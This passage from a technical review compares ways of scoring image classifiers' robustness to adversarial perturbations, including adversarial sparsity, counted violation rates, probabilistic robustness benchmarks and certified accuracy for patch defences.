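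The L2 results don't support that conclusion, since all four defended versions have lower sparsity than the undefended model. The L∞ gains also depend on how well the attack handled the processing step. Olivier and Raj argue that a defence that only obfuscates gradients would not raise sparsity, but this is true only if the restricted attack gets past the obfuscation. The unrestricted attack did, since it broke every image, but it needed to find only one success anywhere in the cube. An inaccurate gradient may do more harm in a small region with few successes. Running the restricted attack for more steps, or with a better approximation of the gradient, would help show whether the gain of 24.1 is real.

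They next tested data augmentation, in which a model trains on altered copies of its training images. These models had no adversarial training.

| Augmentation of every training image | Clean accuracy | L2 sparsity | L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| Crop and resize | 93.7% | 0.225 | 64.0 |
| CutMix (pastes a patch of one image into another) | 94.58% | 0.185 | 50.8 |
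| Mixup (blends two images) | 93.75% | 0.157 | 71.1 |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch) | 94.16% | 0.225 | 62.2 |
| RICAP (assembles crops of four images) | 92.2% | 0.272 | 105 |

Olivier and Raj write that every method except CutMix raised sparsity under both norms, but in their table Mixup lowers L2 sparsity from 0.180 to 0.157, while CutMix lowers only the L∞ figure. RICAP has by far the largest gains, and the RICAP model runs no processing step at test time that might hide the gradient. Its result is therefore better evidence than the JPEG result that a model with 0% adversarial accuracy can still be harder to attack than another.

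Olivier and Raj also suggest that RICAP combined with adversarial training might beat the best existing combinations. But in earlier experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, which they cite, CutMix was the best augmentation to combine with adversarial training and RICAP was the worst. Olivier and Raj suspect that augmentation and adversarial training interfere with each other, which may be true. Even so, a researcher who had used sparsity to decide which augmentation to try first would have started with RICAP.

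Sparsity can also be informative when accuracy is not. Some researchers had thought that vision transformers, a different kind of network, were more resistant to attack. The one tested had 97% clean accuracy, 0% adversarial accuracy and an L2 sparsity of 0.183, which is almost the same as the undefended ResNet-18 and below the 0.225 of the ResNet-18 trained with cropping and resizing. The transformer therefore showed no advantage in this test. At radii well above 0.5, accuracy falls to nearly zero for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but the adversarially trained network's sparsity is more than five times as high. Adversarial training at one radius seems to make attacks harder at much larger radii too.

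The second comparison also produced an artefact. In the adversarially trained model, L2 sparsity has a local peak at the training radius of 0.5, so the model looks slightly more vulnerable when the attacker's limit drops just below that radius. Robustness in the usual sense cannot fall this way, because any change allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one. Olivier and Raj suggest that training had removed successful perturbations from the surface of the sphere but not from its interior, which their metric does not measure.

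### Number or distance

Sparsity may depend less on the number of successful changes than on how far the nearest one is. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, letting it change only a random selection of the colour values. Its success rate fell sharply only when it could change less than about a tenth of them. For L∞ changes, multiplying the radius by m/n, the share of values PGD could change, made the success curves for selections of different sizes nearly coincide. For L2, the factor was √(m/n). Smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

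A locally linear model predicts this. Suppose changing colour value i moves the margin between the top two classes at a constant rate wᵢ. An attacker who controls m values can reduce the margin by ε times the sum of their rates, ignoring signs, which on average is proportional to εm/n. If an attacker who controls every value needs a radius of r, an attacker with a radius of ε must control about a fraction r/ε of the values. Olivier and Raj fix the remaining values at random instead of leaving them unchanged, but in a linear model those random contributions mostly cancel. Except for images very close to the boundary, sparsity is then roughly n·r/ε, which is the distance to the nearest successful perturbation rescaled by n/ε.

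The two readings imply very different numbers of successes. The undefended model has an average L∞ sparsity of about 57. If successful vertices are scattered uniformly, an image with that sparsity has about one success in 2⁵⁷ vertices, or one in 10¹⁷. If the boundary is flat and every colour value matters equally, about one vertex in six succeeds. For a sparsity of 277, the figures are one in 10⁸³ and one in 3.5 million. The image with the higher sparsity has fewer successes under both readings, but a count calculated from sparsity could be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

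Real networks are not exactly linear, and Godfrey and colleagues report averages over whole datasets, so individual images may well not follow the pattern. Olivier and Raj argue that sparsity is distinct from distance because a model could have one very close adversarial example and few others. That is possible, but to show that it happens in practice, they would have to report sparsity and minimum distance for the same images.

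### Counting unsafe inputs

On much smaller problems, researchers have counted unsafe inputs with formal guarantees. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) studies binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, on MNIST digits reduced to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels. The attacker may flip a few pixels. Up to two flips give 5,051 possible images, and exactly five give about 75 million.

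Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, translates the network and the attacker's limit into a logical formula with one solution for each successful change. An approximate counter then divides the solutions at random into small groups, counts one group and scales up the result. At the default settings, each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with at least 80% confidence. Baluta and colleagues also prove that exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

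Baluta and colleagues' counts, which are averages over 30 test images, show how hard it is to rank models in this way. For the network with the lowest clean accuracy, 76%, about 11% of the changes with up to two flips succeeded, and 22% of those with five. At five flips, this network had the fewest adversarial inputs and the most accurate network had the most. Baluta and colleagues write that this was true at every size tested, but in their table two other networks had the fewest and the most when there were fewer flips. The most accurate network's average at five flips also may not be comparable with the rest, because it covers just 13 images. The counter exceeded its 24-hour limit on the other 17.

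In a comparison of plain networks with adversarially trained versions, the plain one had fewer adversarial inputs in 11 of 16 cases. In all but one of those cases, the two counts differed by less than a factor of 1.8. Averaging over 30 images should reduce the error, but the guarantee on a single count is not enough to tell which network is better.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) extended counting to ordinary networks. It measures the violation rate, the share of inputs in a given region for which the network breaks a safety rule. The exact method uses a verifier to check whether the region contains any violations and whether it contains any safe inputs. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The violation rate is the unsafe pieces' combined share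 of the original region.

Exact counting took between three and four hours for small networks with two inputs, and did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five. Marzari and colleagues therefore devised an approximate method called CountingProVe. It splits a region so that each part holds about half of the violations found by sampling, keeps one part at random, and repeats this until an exact count is quick. It then scales the count back up to get a bound on the violation rate. Running the whole procedure many times makes the bound unlikely to be wrong. For the five-input networks, CountingProVe produced intervals 3 to 5 percentage points wide in about two hours, with at least 99% confidence.

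Marzari and colleagues also applied CountingProVe to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks have five inputs and 300 hidden units. One safety rule fails in 34 of its 45 networks, and an ordinary verifier gives the same result for all 34. CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% for one network and between 0.45% and 5.01% for another, after about four hours each. Marzari and colleagues list choosing the safest model as a use for such counts, but the intervals they report for five of these networks all overlap, so the five cannot be ranked from them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs rather than five, and neither method has handled close to that many.

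### Comparing strong defences

Adversarially trained models remain correct on some images whatever the attack tries. Such images have no successful change for sparsity to measure, so Olivier and Raj leave them out and average over the vulnerable ones. They used the first 1,000 vulnerable CIFAR-10 test images for each model and measured adversarial accuracy with the two PGD variants in AutoAttack. These are some of their L∞ results:

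| Model | Adversarial accuracy | L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 0% | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with one-step attacks | 40.08% | 229 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with ten-step attacks | 47.19% | 277 |
| ResNet-18, training method of Rade and Moosavi | 57.5% | 209 |
| WideResNet-70-16, training method of Gowal and colleagues with extra data | 62.5% | 215 |
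| WideResNet-70-16, training method of Rebuffi and colleagues | 65.83% | 202 |

Adversarial training raises both adversarial accuracy and sparsity well above those of the undefended model. Among the eleven adversarially trained models with L∞ results, however, higher accuracy tends to go with lower sparsity, with a correlation of about −0.76. For L2, the correlation is only 0.19. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 53.4% adversarial accuracy also had a slightly lower L2 sparsity (0.415) than a ResNet-18 with 39.5% accuracy (0.426).

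Olivier and Raj infer that higher accuracy need not mean many fewer adversarial perturbations, and that many benchmark gains come from removing the last few perturbations around images that were already almost robust. They recognise that this would lower the average sparsity, because images that become robust are no longer included in the average.

Suppose four images are vulnerable in one model, with sparsities of 100, 200, 300 and 400. A second model makes the last two robust and leaves the first two unchanged.

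| How to average | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Over the images vulnerable in each model | 250 | 150 |
| Over the two images vulnerable in both | 150 | 150 |
| Over all four, with robust images scored at 3,072 | 250 | 1,611 |

The second model does no worse on any image, yet the published averaging method gives it the lower score. A defence that raised each of the four sparsities by 10 would score 260, higher than either model's score, even though an attacker could still change the model's answer on every image.

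This effect could account for the whole difference between the ten-step ResNet-18 and the last WideResNet in the table. If every image outside the adversarial accuracy counts as vulnerable, 52.81% of images are vulnerable in the ResNet-18 and 34.17% in the WideResNet. If the images vulnerable in the WideResNet are all vulnerable in the ResNet-18 too, with the same sparsity in both models, then the images vulnerable only in the ResNet-18 would have to average about 415 for the overall average to fall from 277 to 202. That would require a wide spread among images, but Olivier and Raj do find a wider spread in adversarially trained models than in the undefended one. Their data therefore don't show that any image is more exposed in the WideResNet than in the ResNet-18.

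Some evidence suggests that images with high sparsity become robust first, though the association is modest. Olivier and Raj used an image's sparsity in the undefended model to predict whether an adversarially trained model would classify it correctly, with 67% precision at the threshold where false positives and false negatives were equally common.

Their claim about the number of perturbations may still be literally true, because the most vulnerable images account for almost all the successful perturbations in the test set. Under uniform scatter, an image with a sparsity of 100 has 2²⁰⁰ times as many as one with a sparsity of 300. This imbalance also makes the number unattractive as a score, since a defence could make 99 images in 100 completely robust, leave the most vulnerable one as it was, and hardly reduce the total.

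Olivier and Raj mention that giving robust images the maximum score, n for L∞ or π for L2, would keep the group of images fixed. The ten-step ResNet-18 would then average about 1,600 and the WideResNet about 2,090, the same order as their accuracy. The new score would mostly reflect accuracy, because each extra percentage point of accuracy would add about 28 to the average, while the full range of sparsity among the adversarially trained models, from 202 to 277, would be worth less than two percentage points. A smaller maximum would give sparsity more weight, but the WideResNet would fall behind the ResNet-18 if robust images scored less than about 415, and the threat model provides no basis for choosing their score.

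### Sparsity as a research tool

Later researchers have treated sparsity as a supporting measure or tried to replace it. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) changes the loss function in a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks. The paper bases its claim of improvement on robust accuracy, and reports sparsity at four radii among several measures meant to explain why the new loss helps.

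Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, object that sparsity describes only one radius at a time. They propose adversarial hypervolume, which uses PGD at several radii to find the lowest margin between the model's confidence in the true class and in its nearest rival. The score is the area under the curve of these margins, with negative margins counted as zero. It covers every image, robust or not, so images don't drop out as a model improves. It also depends on the model's confidence, which can change without changing any of its answers. Guo and colleagues illustrate sparsity as the proportion of perturbations at a given radius that fail, but it is the size of the region an attacker must search. If specialists can misread the number this way, readers of a leaderboard probably would too.

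A researcher comparing two versions of a defence can manage most of these difficulties by averaging over the images that are vulnerable in both versions, reporting each norm separately and checking that more attack steps don't lower the sparsity. If both versions have 0% adversarial accuracy, any difference in sparsity that remains after these checks is one that accuracy would miss. But a leaderboard would need one set of images that is vulnerable in every entry, and that set would shrink each time someone submitted a better defence.

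## The case for measuring the probability of failure

Safety engineers seldom require that a component never fail. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) points out that standards such as IEC 61508, for industrial control systems, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, set acceptable levels of risk according to how critical the system is. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2018) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. Its example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network is probably too large to verify, and it will almost certainly make some errors, so learning that at least one exists does little to help the manufacturer decide whether to deploy it. The paper instead proposes estimating how often the network fails when its inputs vary at random, and comparing that probability with the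 risk that is acceptable for the application.

### Defining the probability

Take an image x with true label y, and a distribution D of random changes δ within the radius. The model's probabilistic robustness at x is

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from D

Unlike adversarial sparsity, this definition involves no search. There are two common ways to turn it into a score for a test set. One is the mean of PR(x) over the images. The other sets a tolerance ρ and counts the images that meet it:

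ProbAcc(ρ) = #( PR(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ρ ) / N

If every image fails for 1% of changes, mean accuracy is 99% and ProbAcc(0.01) is 100%. If one image in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, both scores are 99%.

Suppose one in a million permitted changes to an image makes the model misclassify it. If changes are drawn uniformly, the image's PR is 0.999999, and 10,000 random trials have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. A gradient search such as PGD may find one within a few dozen steps, and the image then contributes 0 to worst-case accuracy. If a camera delivers 30 images a second with fresh noise in each, a failure occurs about once every nine hours. That rate might be tolerable in photo-sorting software, but hardly in a braking system.

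Random noise can affect a model far less than an attack of the same maximum size. Suppose all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image equally affect a linear model's margin between the top two classes. Most of the effects of uniform noise cancel, so the standard deviation of the change in margin is only 1/96 of the change an L∞ attacker can cause.

The score also depends on D, which Webb and colleagues call the input model. D can represent the changes that an engineer expects in use, or give extra weight to those that would do the most damage. The choice of D affects the score even at a fixed radius. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 0.12. The network kept the right answer for 47% of uniform changes but only 31% of Gaussian ones.

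### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling applies random changes to an image, runs the model on each changed version and counts the errors. It works well when errors are common, but it needs around 100 million runs for a single image to estimate a probability of one in a million to within about 10%. If n runs produce no errors, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 3/n.

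Webb and colleagues adapted adaptive multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Their method uses the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. This difference is negative while the model is right and reaches zero when it is wrong.

1. Draw 10,000 random changes and compute this number for each.
2. Find the level that the highest tenth of them reach. The probability of reaching it is about 0.1.
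3. Discard the other nine tenths and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, refusing any step that would take it below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above it.
5. Repeat from the second step with the new set until the level reaches zero, then multiply the probabilities from all the rounds.

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes about six rounds, and estimating one in a trillion takes about twelve. Plain sampling would need a million times as many runs for the smaller probability as for the larger. The procedure stops and returns zero if the running product falls below a preset threshold, because otherwise it would never finish on a network that cannot fail.

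Their first test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and that the other 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. The splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. For the rarest failures on larger networks, the main evidence of accuracy was that the estimates stabilised as the number of random steps grew.

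Later estimators use more information about the model. Zhao lists one that combines gradients with Monte Carlo sampling, and others that replace pixel noise with rotations and translations. He also warns against classing every method that uses random noise under probabilistic robustness. Randomized smoothing, for example, uses noise to prove a worst-case claim.

### Training for most perturbations

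Adversarial training minimises the average, over training images, of the highest loss that any permitted change can produce. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that this makes the model overcompensate for a few rare changes, at the expense of its clean accuracy. They replace the highest loss with one that ignores a share ρ of the changes:

u_ρ(x, y) = the smallest u for which P( L(f(x + δ), y) > u ) ≤ ρ

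Training then minimises the average of u_ρ. Suppose 98% of the changes around an image give a loss of 0.1 and the other 2% give a loss of 5. The worst-case loss is 5, and u_ρ is also 5 at ρ = 0.01, but u_ρ is only 0.1 at ρ = 0.05. If the loss counts errors, u_ρ is 1 when more than a share ρ of the changes cause an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of images that fail the ProbAcc(ρ) test. Even at ρ = 0, u_ρ is slightly weaker than the worst case, because it ignores errors whose total probability is zero.

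Since u_ρ is hard to minimise directly, Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound borrowed from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the changes, and equals

min over α of ( α + E[ max(L − α, 0) ] / ρ )

The algorithm draws random changes, adjusts α towards the loss that only the worst share of them exceeds, and updates the model using the losses above α.

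They also prove that the relaxation can remove the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. For two classes of Gaussian data and a linear classifier, requiring robustness to all but a share ρ of L2 changes reduces accuracy by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, for any ρ above zero. When ρ = 0, the reduction does not vanish. The geometry suggests that the relaxed requirement reduces accuracy so little because it is weak. In 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier can resist 99% of the changes in an L2 ball with a margin of only 4% of the ball's radius. To resist all but one in a million, it needs a margin of about 9%.

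*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) summarises a second theorem as showing that probabilistically robust learning needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, whereas adversarial learning can need arbitrarily many. The theorem establishes this for specially constructed families of classifiers, so it doesn't show that image classifiers behave this way.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, with uniform noise at the usual L∞ radius of 8/255, the new method scored 88.55% on ProbAcc(0.01), compared with 82.32% for PGD-based adversarial training and 79.17% for standard training. Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six percentage points over every rival, but their table gives 82.90% for the best rival, a lead of 5.65 points. The new method's clean accuracy was 93.82%, more than nine points above that of PGD training. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy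 was 0.71%, compared with 47.07% for PGD training.

### A benchmark for probabilistic robustness

Zhang and colleagues published PRBench in November 2025 as the first benchmark devoted to probabilistic robustness (PR). It covers 229 models, trained by 13 methods on 7 datasets with 10 architectures. These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255 and tested with uniform noise. PR is averaged over the images that the model classifies correctly when unmodified. The generalisation gap is the difference in PR between training and test images at radius 0.03, in percentage points.

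| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR at radius 0.03 | PR at radius 0.12 | Generalisation gap | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 6.24 | 3 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 4.83 | 3 |
| CVaR (Robey and colleagues) | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 3.90 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 11.69 | 160 |
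| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 11.40 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 10.29 | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 7.28 | 27 |

The noise, CVaR and AT-PR methods aim for probabilistic robustness. AT-PR is a kind of adversarial training that runs several PGD attacks on each image, picks the adversarial example surrounded by the widest region of errors, and trains on that example. TRADES penalises the model when its output on an attacked image differs from its output on the original. KL-PGD, which Zhang and colleagues added as a diagnostic, generates attacks as TRADES does but trains on them as PGD training does.

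Adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness in these figures, while training on random changes improves only one. Zhang and colleagues say that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. They call this a bold hypothesis, limited to their evaluation setting and meant to prompt further tests.

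Part of the asymmetry is logical. A defence that removes every error around an image raises its PR to 1 under any distribution within the radius, but if a defence removes only most of them, a gradient search may still find one that remains. A model trained with CVaR, for example, kept 41.79% accuracy against PGD with ten steps and 33.45% with twenty, but none against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner. The drop from ten steps to twenty suggests that the shorter attack stopped too early.

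Robey and colleagues presented their algorithm, CVaR, as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench it took twice as long per epoch as PGD training. Plain noise training was ten times faster than PGD training and scored higher than CVaR on PR at both radii in the table.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhang and two contributors to PRBench, Zhao and Khastgir, derive a lower bound on PR and train the model to raise it. Their bound is an instance of Markov's inequality: the probability of failure is at most the average loss under random noise, divided by the smallest loss that any misclassified image can have. Raising the bound therefore means lowering this average loss, which is also the aim of plain noise training. Their method estimates the average from adversarial examples and gives the most extreme ones less weight to correct for oversampling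 them. They report consistent gains in PR.

### Which images count

Robey and colleagues rank the same kinds of training differently from Zhang and colleagues, largely because the two groups average over different images. Robey and colleagues count every test image, while Zhang and colleagues count only those that the model classifies correctly when unmodified. Zhang and colleagues consider the earlier practice a mistake, because a model that keeps giving a wrong answer is not robust. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each answer with the true label, so it gives no credit for a repeated wrong answer. One of the papers that Zhang and colleagues quote in support says that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0, which is a reason to include it with that score.

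Multiplying each PRBench score by the model's clean accuracy puts the results on roughly the same footing:

| Training method | ProbAcc(0.01), Robey and colleagues, all images | ProbAcc(0.01), PRBench, correct images only | PRBench converted to all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 92.6% | 83.2% |

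The two sources' results for PGD training are almost identical when calculated over the same images. Their results for CVaR still differ, and its clean accuracy was four points lower in PRBench. On the converted scale, adversarial training no longer scores higher than standard training, and plain noise training scores well above both, at 89.4%.

Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 at larger radii. With uniform noise at radius 0.12, about 31 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, mean PR over all images is about 80% for PGD training, 66% for noise training and 45% for standard training. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, however, PGD training reduced clean accuracy from 79.94% to 63.32%, and standard training has the higher mean PR even at radius 0.12, at about 70% compared with 59%. Adversarial training makes the remaining correct answers more stable, but the loss of clean accuracy counts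 against it for a user who cares about how often the system is right under noise.

The generalisation gaps must also refer to a different set of images from the PR scores beside them. A test score of 99.63% allows a gap of at most 0.37 points, but the table gives 11.40. The gaps would make sense if they included misclassified images, and would then largely measure how much better the model classifies its training images than new ones. Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that noise and CVaR training have smaller gaps because their objectives lack a term associated with overfitting in adversarial training. The figures are consistent with that, though KL-PGD and standard training have similar gaps.

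### Telling strong defences apart

Scores can rank defences reliably only if they differ by more than their error, and PRBench's probabilistic robustness (PR) scores for strong defences barely do. Across its six adversarial training methods for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PR at radius 0.03 ranges from 99.27% to 99.63%, and the top five scores are within 0.10 points of one another. Accuracy under AutoAttack for the same six models ranges from 44.77% to 49.05%, a spread about twelve times as wide. On MNIST, the six PR scores at the training radius are between 99.83% and 99.88%.

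A PR of 99.55% measured on about 8,000 correctly classified images could have a 95% margin of error of up to 0.14 points if the failures are concentrated in a few images. Comparing two models on the same images would reduce this margin, but PRBench does not report such comparisons. It gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same TRADES model, with a clean accuracy of 83.34% in both. The model's ProbAcc(0.01) is 98.22% in one set, which would rank it first of the six methods, and 98.11% in the other, which would rank it behind KL-PGD.

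The number of trials also limits the precision of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues draw 100 random changes per image, so an image meets the 0.01 tolerance if at most one of them causes an error. An image whose true failure probability is 2% would still pass about 40% of the time. A hundred trials are also too few to distinguish a failure probability of one in ten thousand from one in a billion, a difference that would matter a great deal to a safety engineer.

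Someone who wants to rank models this way has better options. Larger radii separate the models more, and at a radius of 0.12 the six scores range from 93.24% to 94.85%. Failure rates are also easier to compare than success rates, since 0.73% is about twice 0.37% even though 99.27% and 99.63% look alike. Splitting can measure far smaller probabilities, which an evaluator could compare on a logarithmic scale, but it is slow. Webb and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes per estimate on a network with about two million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 test images would occupy one machine for 5 to 15 weeks.

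### Random faults and searching adversaries

The case for measuring the probability of failure is strong when nobody is trying to cause an error. Noise training took no longer than standard training and kept the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy within a percentage point of the standard model's. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, so the model misclassified about one more ordinary image in nine in return for resistance to attacks that may never occur. A ranking by worst-case accuracy would place the noise-trained model last, tied with the undefended one, even though it was right far more often than the undefended model under uniform noise at radius 0.12.

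However, the probability of failure is useful only if the distribution used to calculate it resembles the changes the network will meet in use. Independent noise on every colour value is a fair model of some sensor faults, but its effects tend to cancel. Glare, rain or a tilted camera alters many values together, so a score of 99% under uniform noise is a poor guide to the failure rate in bad weather. A worst-case result covers every distribution within its radius, though glare may well fall outside that radius too. Zhao adds that safety is a property of whole systems, including their backups and human supervision, and that no rigorous method yet exists for converting a network's PR into a failure rate for the system that contains it.

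A high PR can be badly misleading when a model faces an adversary. The noise-trained model had a PR of 99.12%, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that where there is "an explicit and effective adversary", the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are. Their method might miss the nearest errors altogether, since they can lie in a region whose probability is below the stopping threshold, or even zero.

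## The case that certified accuracy overstates security

A proof covers every change within the radius, so certified accuracy does not depend on how rare an error is. Cullen and colleagues accept the proofs but argue that people read too much into them. They warn, in a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security" to users who miss the technical details.

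### What a certificate proves

Researchers usually describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues point out that this description assumes the model's answer is right and nobody has altered the image. An evaluator with a clean, labelled test set can check both assumptions, but a deployed model receives unlabelled images of unknown origin. If an attacker has already pushed an image across a decision boundary, its certificate may measure the distance back to the correct class.

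Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores the image and always favours the same class with probability 0.75. In the randomized smoothing formula with σ = 0.5, that probability gives every image a certified radius of about 0.34. All of these certificates are valid, but the user learns nothing about the images from them.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image. They consider only the absence of a certificate reliable enough to act on. Adversarial examples tend to lie near decision boundaries and may therefore get smaller certificates, but the researchers regard this as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it.

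They also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the region that a verifier has proved safe and search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This affects the attacker's effort more than the benchmark score, since a validly certified region contains no errors to find. An attacker with white-box access could compute the certificates anyway.

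### Certifying the image that arrives

A large enough certificate does show that an attack has not changed the model's answer. Let x be the original image, z the image the model receives, and ε the maximum distance the attacker can move an image. Distance is symmetric, so x lies within ε of z. If the certificate for z has a radius of at least ε, then x is inside the certified region and the model gives x and z the same answer.

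Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, state a theorem about a model that answers only when it can certify its answer at radius ε and otherwise abstains. If the attacker stays within ε, the model never gives an answer that the attack has changed. The certificate proves that any alteration within that limit made no difference to the answer, though it does not show whether anyone altered the image. Cullen and colleagues concede that predictions stay constant against an attacker who keeps to the certified norm and radius.

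Suppose an image lies 0.3 from the nearest decision boundary. An attacker who can move the image by at most 0.5 can push it at most 0.2 past the boundary, so a valid certificate for the attacked image has a radius of at most 0.2. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 will abstain. An attacker with a limit of 1.0 could push the image 0.7 past the boundary, where it might receive a valid certificate of 0.6 for the wrong class. In general, a valid certificate for a successful adversarial example cannot be larger than the change that produced the example.

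The objection therefore applies when attackers exceed the certified radius or alter the image in another way, such as by rotating it. It also applies when the model misclassifies the original image, and when a reader takes the certificate as proof that the answer is correct.

As Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can make a system that abstains less useful by causing its checks to fail. In the example above, the attacker with a limit of 0.5 could not obtain a certified wrong answer but could turn an answer into a refusal. To rule this out, the model's answer has to be stable within 2ε of the original image x, because the certified region around z may extend that far from x. Certified accuracy at ε therefore overstates how often such a system would keep giving certified correct answers under attack. Certified accuracy at 2ε is the relevant figure if moving an image never reduces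 its certified radius by more than the distance moved, which is true of the Lipschitz certificate.

### Deployed certificates and benchmark scores

Mangal and colleagues distinguish certifying a model's answers in deployment from certifying them on a labelled test set. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the classifier that ignores its input would have a certificate for every CIFAR-10 image but score only 10%, because the dataset's ten classes are equally common. Cullen and colleagues' central objection is therefore much stronger against individual certificates in deployment than against certified accuracy as a benchmark score.

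A user still cannot judge from the score how far to trust a certificate. Suppose a model is correct and certified on 60 of 100 test images, wrong but certified on 5, and uncertified on the other 35. Its certified accuracy is 60%, and about 8% of its certified predictions are wrong. Another model with the same certified accuracy might make no such errors or many more.

Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy, taken over the whole distribution of images, is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who respects the norm and radius. A test set only samples that distribution. With 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives 95% confidence that the true figure is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured one. That estimate is useful only if future images resemble the test images, and Cullen and colleagues doubt that the usual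 research datasets are diverse enough. They add that a radius means little without context, because all the other images in one dataset might lie within a distance of 2 from a given image, while in another dataset none might.

### Images that already carry a patch

Certified accuracy is normally measured on clean images, so it does not show whether a defence can certify an image after an attack. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this for patch attacks, in which the attacker may replace any pixels inside one small square of the image but none outside it. The symmetry argument also applies here, because restoring the original pixels is itself a permitted change to the patched image. A certificate for the patched image therefore covers the original. Zhou and colleagues credit this use of certificates to Yatsura and colleagues (2023).

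PatchCURE, the leading defence of its type, blanks out parts of the image with masks. It certifies a clean image if the model gives the same answer under every pair of masks. If a clean image passes this test, a patched version that the model misclassifies can never pass it. One of the masks covers the patch, which makes the masked patched image identical to the masked original. The model then gives its original answer, which differs from its answer on the unmasked patched image, so PatchCURE cannot certify the patched image.

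MRCert uses up to four masks. It searches for a first mask after which the answer stays the same whichever three masks it adds next. If it finds one, it returns that answer and certifies it. The first mask is meant to remove the attacker's patch, and the others to test whether a second patch could change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues score this ability by adversarial certified accuracy. They take the patched images that the undefended model misclassifies and count the share for which the defence returns the correct label with a certificate. They attacked 500 images from each dataset. These are the ImageNet results:

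| Patch size and score | MRCert | PatchCURE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels: correct answers on all patched images | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 16 pixels: correct and certified | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| 16 pixels: adversarial certified accuracy | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| 32 pixels: correct answers on all patched images | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| 32 pixels: correct and certified | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 pixels: adversarial certified accuracy | 24.8% | 0.0% |

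PatchCURE's zeros follow from its design and do not mean that it fails to resist patches. It gave the correct answer more often than MRCert at both sizes, but it cannot guarantee that its answer on a particular patched image is the one it would have given without the patch.

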